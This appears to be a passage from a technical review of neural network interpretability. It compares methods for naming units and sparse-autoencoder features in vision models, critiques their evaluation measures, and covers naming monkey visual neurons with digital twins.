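The highest score of any original CLIP unit was 0.01 in every layer tested. The best sparse features scored between 0.57 and 0.86 when the autoencoder had as many features as the layer had units, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many. These maximum scores don't show how a typical feature performs, and having more features raises the chance of a high maximum. The result for equal numbers is therefore more persuasive.

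Part of that contrast probably comes from the score, which weights images by the unit's activations, rescaled so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. An ordinary CLIP unit is rarely near its minimum, so most images get a middling weight. Its score is then close to the average similarity of random photographs, even if its strongest responses are all to parrots. A sparse feature is zero for most images, so those images don't count. The score therefore favours sparsity, which the autoencoder's training enforces.

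*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) found that the Monosemanticity Score depends strongly on which network is used to measure similarity between images, because some networks rate nearly all images as similar. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) used a different test in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, where one language model describes a feature and a model then predicts the feature's activations from the description. The researchers checked the score from this test in a user study and compared it with the usual measures, including reconstruction error, sparsity and the Monosemanticity Score. The usual measures correlated neither with this score nor with one another. So a claim that sparse features are more interpretable depends heavily on the measure used.

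### What the reconstruction leaves out

Sparse features describe the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$, not the activations themselves, and the simple penalty distorts the reconstruction in a predictable way. If one feature with a direction of length one has a true strength of $s$, training minimises $(s - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which gives

$$z = \max\!\big(0,\; s - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big).$$

With λ at 0.2, a feature of strength 1 shrinks to 0.9 and one of strength 0.08 disappears. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) gives this suppression of weaker features as a reason for the newer TopK design, which drops the penalty and keeps a fixed number of the strongest features. Pach and colleagues kept about 20 per image. TopK avoids the shrinking, but anything in the image that those 20 features don't capture becomes part of the error.

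Errors are also likely where many true features are active together, as with the parrot and the phone. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that autoencoders recover true features less well when those features are not very sparse. A low reconstruction error would not rule out poor recovery, because the wrong combination of features can rebuild the activations perfectly.

Sparse features therefore need the same test as units. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a coherent set of top images does not show that a feature influences the model, and *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls for controlled interventions. Pach and colleagues ran one on LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. By changing a single feature in its image encoder, they could insert the feature's concept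 into the answers or suppress it.

### Random directions and chosen ones

Rotating a layer at random destroyed most of Network Dissection's labels, which suggested that a network's own axes are special. Zhou and colleagues found further evidence for this with ablation. They rotated the last convolutional layers of AlexNet and ResNet-18, then removed one rotated direction at a time. The worst-hit class generally lost less accuracy than when they removed a unit from the original layer.

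However, both experiments compare units with random mixtures, while Net2Vec and the relevant subspaces are mixtures chosen for a purpose. Units can be better than random mixtures and still be worse than chosen ones. The chosen mixtures also depend to some extent on the good units. For 82% of concepts in AlexNet's fifth layer, units that outlined the concept well on their own tended to get larger weights in the combination.

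Pach and colleagues found that sparse features outperformed single units in CLIP, but this doesn't show that the same would happen in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet or VGG-16. They took CLIP's activations from points in a transformer where no ReLU acts on the individual units. According to Godfrey and colleagues, a ReLU is what singles out the units' own directions, so there was little reason to expect CLIP's units to match concepts.

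Even with a ReLU, how well units match concepts depends on how the network is trained. When Zhou and colleagues randomly switched off half of AlexNet's fifth-layer units in each training step, the network spread its information about each class over many units. It lost only two points of accuracy, but far fewer of its units matched a concept.

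## Naming units in free text with vision-language models

Network Dissection cannot name a unit that detects the corners of rooms, because "corner" is not among its annotated concepts. Since 2022, researchers have increasingly used other AI models to write the names. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose a name and an image generator draw it, then measure how strongly the pictures activate the unit. Almost any phrase can now serve as a label, but such labels are harder to check because nobody has annotated where something like "table-based exercise" appears in a collection of photographs.

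### From a list of concepts to written descriptions

MILAN (2022) describes the image regions where a unit is most active, using a captioning model trained on human annotations. The most probable caption is often too general to be useful, so MILAN penalizes descriptions that are common overall. Suppose "animal" has a probability of 0.9 for these regions and 0.3 for images in general, while "dog" has 0.8 and 0.05. In its simplest form, the score is the logarithm of the ratio, which is ln(0.9/0.3) = 1.1 for "animal" and ln(0.8/0.05) = 2.8 for "dog", so MILAN selects "dog". Zaigrajew and colleagues object that MILAN's descriptions are often too specific for units that respond to a broad concept, and this kind of score may encourage that.

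CLIP-Dissect (2023) needs no human descriptions. It runs a set of photographs through both the network and CLIP, which measures how well each photograph fits each word on a list. It then labels each unit with the word whose fit across the photographs best matches the unit's activations, according to a softened version of MILAN's score. The list can be very long (the default has 20,000 common English words), but a user still has to supply it.

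Describe-and-Dissect (2025) names units without a fixed list of concepts. It takes the images that activate a unit most and crops out the most active regions. One model captions the crops, and a language model summarises the captions into possible names. An image generator then makes pictures of each name, and the unit's response to the pictures helps to choose between the names.

MAIA (2024) is a vision-language model that acts as an agent, choosing which tools to use. It can look up the images that activate a unit, generate new images or edit existing ones. To test whether a unit responds to dog collars, for example, it could remove the collar from a photograph and check whether the activation drops. Zaigrajew and colleagues consider such agents complex and hard to inspect, and designed LINE as a simpler alternative with a fixed sequence of steps.

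### LINE's loop

LINE needs only a unit's activations, not the network's weights or gradients. It keeps a scoreboard of concepts. To start the scoreboard, LINE measures the unit's average activation on 50 photographs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then adds the five highest-scoring classes and five random ones. It scores all ten again on generated pictures so that their scores are comparable with those of concepts it adds later.

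In each round, the language model Llama 3.1 8B reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept of one to three words. The image generator Stable Diffusion XL draws five pictures of it, with varied camera angles and lighting. The concept's score is the unit's average activation on these pictures. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a concept that summarises the three best, and LINE scores it in the same way. The highest-scoring concept overall becomes the label.

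Zaigrajew and colleagues give a full record for unit 1255 in a ResNet50 trained on Places365 scenes. The scoreboard began with "pool table" at 0.88, "dumbbell" at 0.72, "barbell" at 0.62 and "parallel bars" at 0.35. The other six concepts, including "beer glass" and "leaf beetle", scored below 0.3. The language model then proposed the following.

| Round | Concept | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
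| 1 | parallel bars | 0.35 |
| 2 | flat surface | 0.11 |
| 3 | weightlifting | 1.46 |
| 4 | bar | 0.10 |
| 5 | weighted axis | 0.16 |
| 6 | iron | 0.23 |
| 7 | heavy bar | 0.18 |
| 8 | dumbbell | 0.72 |
| 9 | barbell | 0.62 |
| 10 | weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | table-based exercise | 0.66 |

The label changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting" in round 3. The language model's explanation was that pool tables, dumbbells and barbells all involve weights. Pool tables don't, but the error does no harm because a concept's score depends only on the unit's response. Three of the ten rounds were wasted on concepts already on the scoreboard. LINE uses fixed random seeds, so a repeated concept produces the same pictures and score.

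Zaigrajew and colleagues treat "pool table" as an incorrect first guess. The scores support a weaker conclusion, because only "weightlifting" activated the unit more than "pool table" did, and even "dumbbell" and "barbell" activated it less. The unit may respond to both gyms and games rooms, in which case neither label is complete. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the language model concentrates on the highest-scoring line of thought and can miss a unit's other meanings.

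The search also depends on its starting point. One feature in another network seemed to respond to graduation attire, but LINE didn't find a concept that activated it strongly. The researchers attribute this partly to the ImageNet classes on the first scoreboard, which were unrelated to the feature and gave the language model no useful information.

### How CoSy scores a label

To compare LINE with earlier methods, Zaigrajew and colleagues used CoSy (2024), a benchmark that also relies on generated pictures. It generates pictures of a label and compares the unit's activations on them, $b_1, \ldots, b_m$, with its activations on ordinary control photographs, $a_1, \ldots, a_n$. One measure is the AUC, the share of all pairs in which the generated picture activates the unit more than the photograph. The other is the mean activation difference (MAD), which divides the difference between the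 averages by the standard deviation of the control activations:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{nm} \sum_{i,j} \mathbf{1}[a_i < b_j], \qquad \text{MAD} = \frac{\bar b - \bar a}{\sigma_a}.$$

Suppose the control activations are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and two generated pictures have activations of 2.5 and 4. The generated picture has the higher activation in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUC is 0.88. The generated pictures average 3.25 and the controls average 1.5, with a standard deviation of 1.12. The MAD is the difference between the averages divided by that standard deviation, or 1.57. If the generated pictures had activations of 4 and 5, the AUC would be 1 and the MAD 2.7. If they had activations of 40 and 50, the AUC would still be 1, but the MAD would be 39. LINE uses the plain average during its search partly because good labels often all reach the maximum AUC, which leaves no way to rank them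 by it.

Zaigrajew and colleagues also calculated a correlation on real photographs. SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, estimates how well each photograph fits the label, and the correlation measures how closely these estimates follow the unit's activations. The table gives averages over 100 units per network. (DINOv3 is a vision transformer with the same architecture as ViT-B/16.)

| Network | AUC, LINE | AUC, CLIP-Dissect | AUC, Describe-and-Dissect | Correlation, LINE | Correlation, CLIP-Dissect | Correlation, Describe-and-Dissect |
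|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.057 | 0.041 | 0.044 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.081 | 0.033 | 0.066 |
| ResNet18, Places365 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.051 | 0.029 | 0.064 |
| ResNet50, Places365 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.036 | 0.024 | 0.057 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.026 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| DINOv3 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.032 | 0.009 | 0.011 |

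LINE has the highest AUC on every network. Its MAD is also higher, for example 5.28 against CLIP-Dissect's 3.56 on the ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. On photographs, however, Describe-and-Dissect's labels correlate better with the activations of both Places365 networks. All the correlations are also close to zero, so even the best labels predict little of what these units do on ordinary images. (Describe-and-Dissect's results on the two transformers are unreliable because of a bug in its code.)

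### Choosing and testing labels with the same kind of picture

LINE selects labels by how strongly generated pictures activate the unit, and CoSy then scores them in nearly the same way. Both also used the same image generator. To test the effect of this, Zaigrajew and colleagues ran LINE with a different generator, FLUX, and left CoSy unchanged. LINE's average AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect, and its correlation on photographs hardly changed. The shared generator therefore explains only a small part of LINE's lead. LINE still has a larger advantage with FLUX, because it optimises almost exactly what CoSy measures.

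Another variant keeps the best concept from the first scoreboard and skips all later rounds, to isolate the loop's contribution. Its average AUC was 0.90, so LINE had more than half of its lead over CLIP-Dissect before the language model proposed anything. The later rounds raised the average correlation on photographs only from 0.045 to 0.047, and lowered it on three of the six networks. The language model supplied the final label for about a quarter of the units, but by the correlation measure these new names are barely better on average than the class names they replaced.

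The word lists may also favour LINE. Its first scoreboard draws on the ImageNet class names, which are likely to suit a network trained on those classes. CoSy had added class names to CLIP-Dissect's list, but Zaigrajew and colleagues removed them to test CLIP-Dissect with its original vocabulary. This is a reasonable way to compare the methods as published, but it doesn't show which would do better with the same candidate names.

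Zaigrajew and colleagues also tested some labels by using an image editor to remove the named object from real photographs. When the editor removed a volcano or a steam train, the activation of the unit with that label fell almost to zero. This is more direct evidence than a high score on generated pictures, but the editor sometimes left the object in place or altered something else. It could also change the image's resolution, which by itself seemed to lower activations. A person therefore has to compare each edited photograph with the original, and the paper reports examples but no success rate.

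### Labels that fit only the strongest responses

A label can describe what activates a unit most and still miss most of what the unit responds to. For example, a set of 1,000 photographs might include 100 of dogs, 10 of them poodles, and a unit might have an activation of 1 for every dog and 0 for everything else. Generated pictures of poodles and of dogs in general would all activate the unit fully. With the photographs as the control set, CoSy would therefore give "poodle" and "dog" the same AUC (0.9) and the same MAD (3). The correlation on the photographs would be 1 for "dog" but only 0.30 for "poodle", because the unit is also active for the 90 dogs that are not poodles.

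*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), by Oikarinen and colleagues, proposed two sanity tests for such measures. Each test drastically changes which images are labelled as examples of the concept and checks whether the score changes. Suppose someone deletes the "dog" label from half of the 100 dog photographs. The 50 that are still labelled activate the unit fully, so the AUC between labelled and unlabelled photographs falls only from 1 to 0.95, while the correlation falls from 1 to 0.69. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that neither the AUC nor the MAD passes both tests, and added the correlation for that reason.

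LINE's results suggest that one short name often leaves something out. When Zaigrajew and colleagues joined the three best concepts on the scoreboard with "and", the scores generally improved. On the ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, the correlation rose from 0.057 to 0.097. They kept single labels as the main method because the joined ones could be complicated or consist of synonyms. Still, three different concepts might be a more accurate description of a unit that responds to both weightlifting and pool tables.

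### Comparing strong responses with weak ones

The top images can also mislead when things often appear together in photographs, because it is hard to tell which one the unit responds to. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, describe a sparse-autoencoder feature whose top images nearly all show spiders. Other methods labelled it "spider" or "garden spider", yet generated pictures of spiders activated it only weakly. The feature responds to webs, and one of its top five images shows a web with no spider.

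Contrastive examples help to separate what activates a unit from what else appears in its top images. For each top image, Bouanani and colleagues use CLIP to find the most similar image among those that activate the unit less than average. For the web feature, this produced pictures of spiders and insects without webs. Anything the two sets of images share is unlikely to be what activates the unit.

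The method then removes the common content from CLIP's representation of each top image. If $\mathbf{u}$ represents a top image and $\mathbf{w}$ its contrastive partner, both with length one, the corrected representation is

$$\mathbf{u} - \gamma\,(\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{w})\,\mathbf{w},$$

where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the two coordinates stand for "web" and "spider", with $\mathbf{u} = (0.6, 0.8)$ for a spider in its web and $\mathbf{w} = (0, 1)$ for a spider alone. Without the correction, "spider" is the better match. With $\gamma = 1$ the result is (0.6, 0), and with $\gamma = 0.5$ it is (0.6, 0.4), so "web" wins in both cases. The method averages the corrected representations over the top images, giving more weight to those with stronger activations, and chooses the label closest to that average.

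Bouanani and colleagues compared this with CLIP-Dissect and with Linear Explanations, which fits concepts to a unit's full range of activations. The first two columns of results show the average activation on generated pictures of the label, as a percentage of the unit's highest activation on photographs. The last column shows the correlation with SigLIP's estimates on photographs, averaged over two ResNets and two sparse autoencoders.

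| Method | ResNet50 units | Sparse features | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 31.1% | 53.2% | 0.237 |
| Linear Explanations | 31.0% | 53.7% | 0.276 |
| Contrastive projection | 34.4% | 57.2% | 0.242 |

Contrastive projection found the labels that activate units most strongly, while Linear Explanations better described the full range of activations. This would be expected if the two measures reward different things, so which label is best depends on whether the peak or the full range matters more.

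The sparse features in the table come from a TopK autoencoder. Features from an autoencoder with an ordinary sparsity penalty reached only 34.7% with contrastive projection, about the same as ResNet50 units. So sparse features are not always easier to name.

The correlations are also much higher than in the LINE study. CLIP-Dissect's labels for ResNet50 units averaged 0.21 in this study and about 0.03 in the LINE study, although both used SigLIP. Bouanani and colleagues tested the 200 units with the highest average activation and used a different word list, which may partly explain the difference. Correlations from the two papers aren't directly comparable.

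Contrastive examples also help a model that writes candidate names. Bouanani and colleagues had a vision-language model suggest names for 200 sparse features. Its 600 suggestions included 390 different names on average when it saw only the features' top images, and 529 when it also saw the contrastive images. Adding names written this way to the word list raised the result for ResNet50 units from 34.4% to 41.2%.

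The correction can remove too much. One sparse feature responded to elephants, and its contrastive images showed other animals in similar surroundings. Subtracting them removed most of the animal content, and the resulting label was "elephant tree", a plant. Halving the correction ($\gamma = 0.5$) produced "African elephant". The problem was more serious on photographs of skin, where CLIP barely distinguished the top images from their contrastive partners. With the ordinary word list, full correction gave a correlation of 0.12, compared with 0.21 for CLIP-Dissect. With half the correction and new candidate names from contrastive images, the correlation rose to 0.25, compared with 0.23 for CLIP-Dissect with the same names. There is no general rule yet for choosing $\gamma$.

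### Rejecting labels that fail a test

LINE always returns its highest-scoring concept, even if every concept it scored is poor. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that some units have no clear function and some proposed names are wrong, so a method should be able to reject both. Their method, SIEVE, keeps only units that respond much more strongly to a few images than to most, requiring the 99th percentile of a unit's activations to be more than ten times the median.

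SIEVE takes the 20 images that activate a unit most, crops them to the active region, and groups similar crops, since a unit may respond to several things. It uses CLIP to choose two candidate names for each group from a word list. An image generator then makes pictures from each name, and SIEVE calculates the activation rate, the share of these pictures that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of ordinary photographs do.

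For one unit in a ResNet-18, the label "curly dense coat" had an activation rate of 0.98 and "small round beards" had a rate of 0.26. Ji and colleagues conclude that the second label is probably incorrect. It is certainly the worse of the two, but only 1% of ordinary photographs pass the threshold, so 0.26 is still 26 times the normal rate. Some of the generated images of beards may have shown dogs with curly coats.

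On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, SIEVE's labels had an average activation rate of 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect using the same word list. However, SIEVE discards every name below its initial average and then recalculates the average from the rest, which is bound to raise it. Without this verification step, the figure was 72.9%, still 15 points above CLIP-Dissect, so nearly half of the reported lead comes from dropping the weakest names. SIEVE also leaves out units without a clear preference, which are probably the hardest to name.

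Each unit in the network's final layer stands for one class, so its label can be checked against the class name. By CLIP similarity, SIEVE's labels were about as close to the class names as CLIP-Dissect's (0.791 and 0.787 with the same word list). Verification therefore seems more useful for deciding which labels to withhold than for finding better ones. Like CoSy, it can also miss labels that are too narrow, because "poodle" would easily pass verification for a unit that responds to every dog.

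Generated pictures are least reliable when the network's training images look very different from the generator's. SIEVE's activation rate was 75.5% on a network trained on satellite images, compared with 84.4% on everyday scenes. Zaigrajew and colleagues expect LINE to have similar difficulties with medical images.

### Checking labels with photographs from the web

In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025) used real photographs, which avoid the quirks of an image generator. They tried to name the 64 units in one of the last layers of an InceptionV3 network that recognises ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and highways. They did not use a vision-language model. For each unit, they collected the images that produced at least 80% of its highest activation and those that produced at most 20%. A logic program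 then searched a hierarchy of Wikipedia concepts for a description that fits the objects in the first group but not those in the second. A description's score is the share of these images that it sorts correctly.

To confirm a unit's label, the researchers searched Google Images for it and ran up to 80 of the results through the network. They counted the label as confirmed if at least 80% of these images activated the unit. Of the 64 units, 32 had confirmed labels, such as "crosswalk", "skyscraper" and "dishwasher". The researchers then used a statistical test to compare each confirmed unit's responses to up to 20 further images for its label with its responses to images for the other labels. Of these 32 units, 29 responded significantly more strongly to images for their own label. The exceptions were the units labelled "cars", "plant" and "field".

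The test on new images is a strength, because a name that fits the original photographs by accident should fail it. But the confirmation rule requires only that the named thing activate the unit, not that other things leave it inactive. On average, 53% of other images also activated the 32 confirmed units. The "crosswalk" unit showed a clear difference, since it was active for 81% of crosswalk images and 23% of the others. The "fence" unit was active for 99% of fence images but also for 78% of the others.

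A significant difference in activation doesn't show that a unit detects the concept it is named after, either. The "fence" unit's average activation was 2.96 for fences and 1.80 for other images, but someone who saw only that the unit was active would have little reason to expect a fence. The names of units like this are better read as "responds more to fences than to most things" than as "detects fences".

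### What a statistical guarantee covers

A unit's label might also depend on which photographs researchers happened to collect. Yan and colleagues, whose guarantees came up in connection with adversarial images, treat naming as machine learning in reverse, because it searches for a label that fits a given unit rather than a network that fits given labels. A label can fit the available images by luck, much as a network can memorise its training set, and the risk grows with the number of candidate names.

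The guarantee compares the chosen label $\hat c$ with the best label on the list, $c^*$. If the match between unit and label is the share of images on which they agree (both treated as simply on or off), then with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\text{match}(\hat c) \;\geq\; \text{match}(c^*) - 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $|C|$ is the number of candidate names and $n$ the number of images. For 20,000 names, 50,000 images and 95% confidence, the chosen label is at most 0.023 worse than the best one. With 1,000 images, the margin grows to 0.165. The length of the list matters much less, because only its logarithm enters the formula.

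For other measures, the effective number of images can be far smaller. IoU uses only the images that activate the unit or contain the concept. If there are 500 of them, the margin is about 0.23, which may be too wide to separate a good label from a poor one.

The guarantee is only that the chosen label will be close to the best on a finite list of names. If the right name, such as "corner", is missing from the list, the best available one may be wrong. The guarantee also doesn't carry over directly to LINE, which produces new names based on the scores of earlier ones and tests each on only five generated pictures.

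The label sets that Yan and colleagues build from random resamples also have a guaranteed probability of containing the right label. The guarantee further assumes that the right label is on the list and that it matches the unit better than every other label by a clear margin. Near-synonyms such as "dog" and "puppy" could easily break the second assumption.

In their experiments, the most frequent CLIP-Dissect label for a ResNet-50 unit appeared in 67% of the resamples on average, compared with 79% for Network Dissection. On ConvNeXt, the figures were 54% for CLIP-Dissect and 28% for Network Dissection, so neither method is always more stable. A single published label can therefore be quite uncertain, and reporting its frequency would show this with little extra computation. For CLIP-Dissect, 100 repetitions added only about 30% to the running time, because the activations need to be computed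 only once.

A name that is stable across resamples can still be wrong. If nearly every web in the collection has a spider in it, nearly every resample will too, and the feature for webs could be named "spider" each time. Contrastive images address this problem, but more photographs of the same kind do not.

### Naming neurons in a monkey's brain

*Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to 438 neurons in V1, the first stage of visual processing in the macaque cortex, and 205 neurons in V4, an intermediate stage. Mathematical formulas describe many V1 neurons well, as detectors of edges at particular angles, but no comparable description exists for V4.

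Lad and colleagues could not show a monkey every image of interest, so they used "digital twins", networks trained on recordings to predict each neuron's response. They ran 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through the twins and kept the 15 predicted to activate each neuron most and the 15 predicted to activate it least. The language model Gemini 3.0 Pro described these images in detail and summarised, in a single attempt, what excites the neuron and what suppresses it. An image generator then drew pictures from the summaries, and the researchers adjusted their position, size and angle to suit the neuron.

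Pictures of the exciting features raised the predicted response of 96.1% of V4 neurons above the 95th percentile for natural images, while random photographs did so for about 10%. Pictures of the suppressing features lowered the predicted response of 97.6% of V4 neurons below the 5th percentile. In V1, descriptions of exciting features worked about as well, but descriptions of suppressing features worked for only 56% of neurons. Lad and colleagues suggest that some of the simple patterns that matter in V1 may be hard to put into words.

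Describing both ends of the range improves on methods that use only the strongest responses, though it still leaves out the middle. A larger problem is that the twins were used both to select the images and to evaluate the results. If a twin mispredicts a neuron's responses, the description can pass the test and still be wrong about the neuron in the animal, much as a label for an artificial unit can do well on generated pictures and poorly on photographs. Showing the generated pictures to monkeys while recording from the same neurons would test the descriptions independently.
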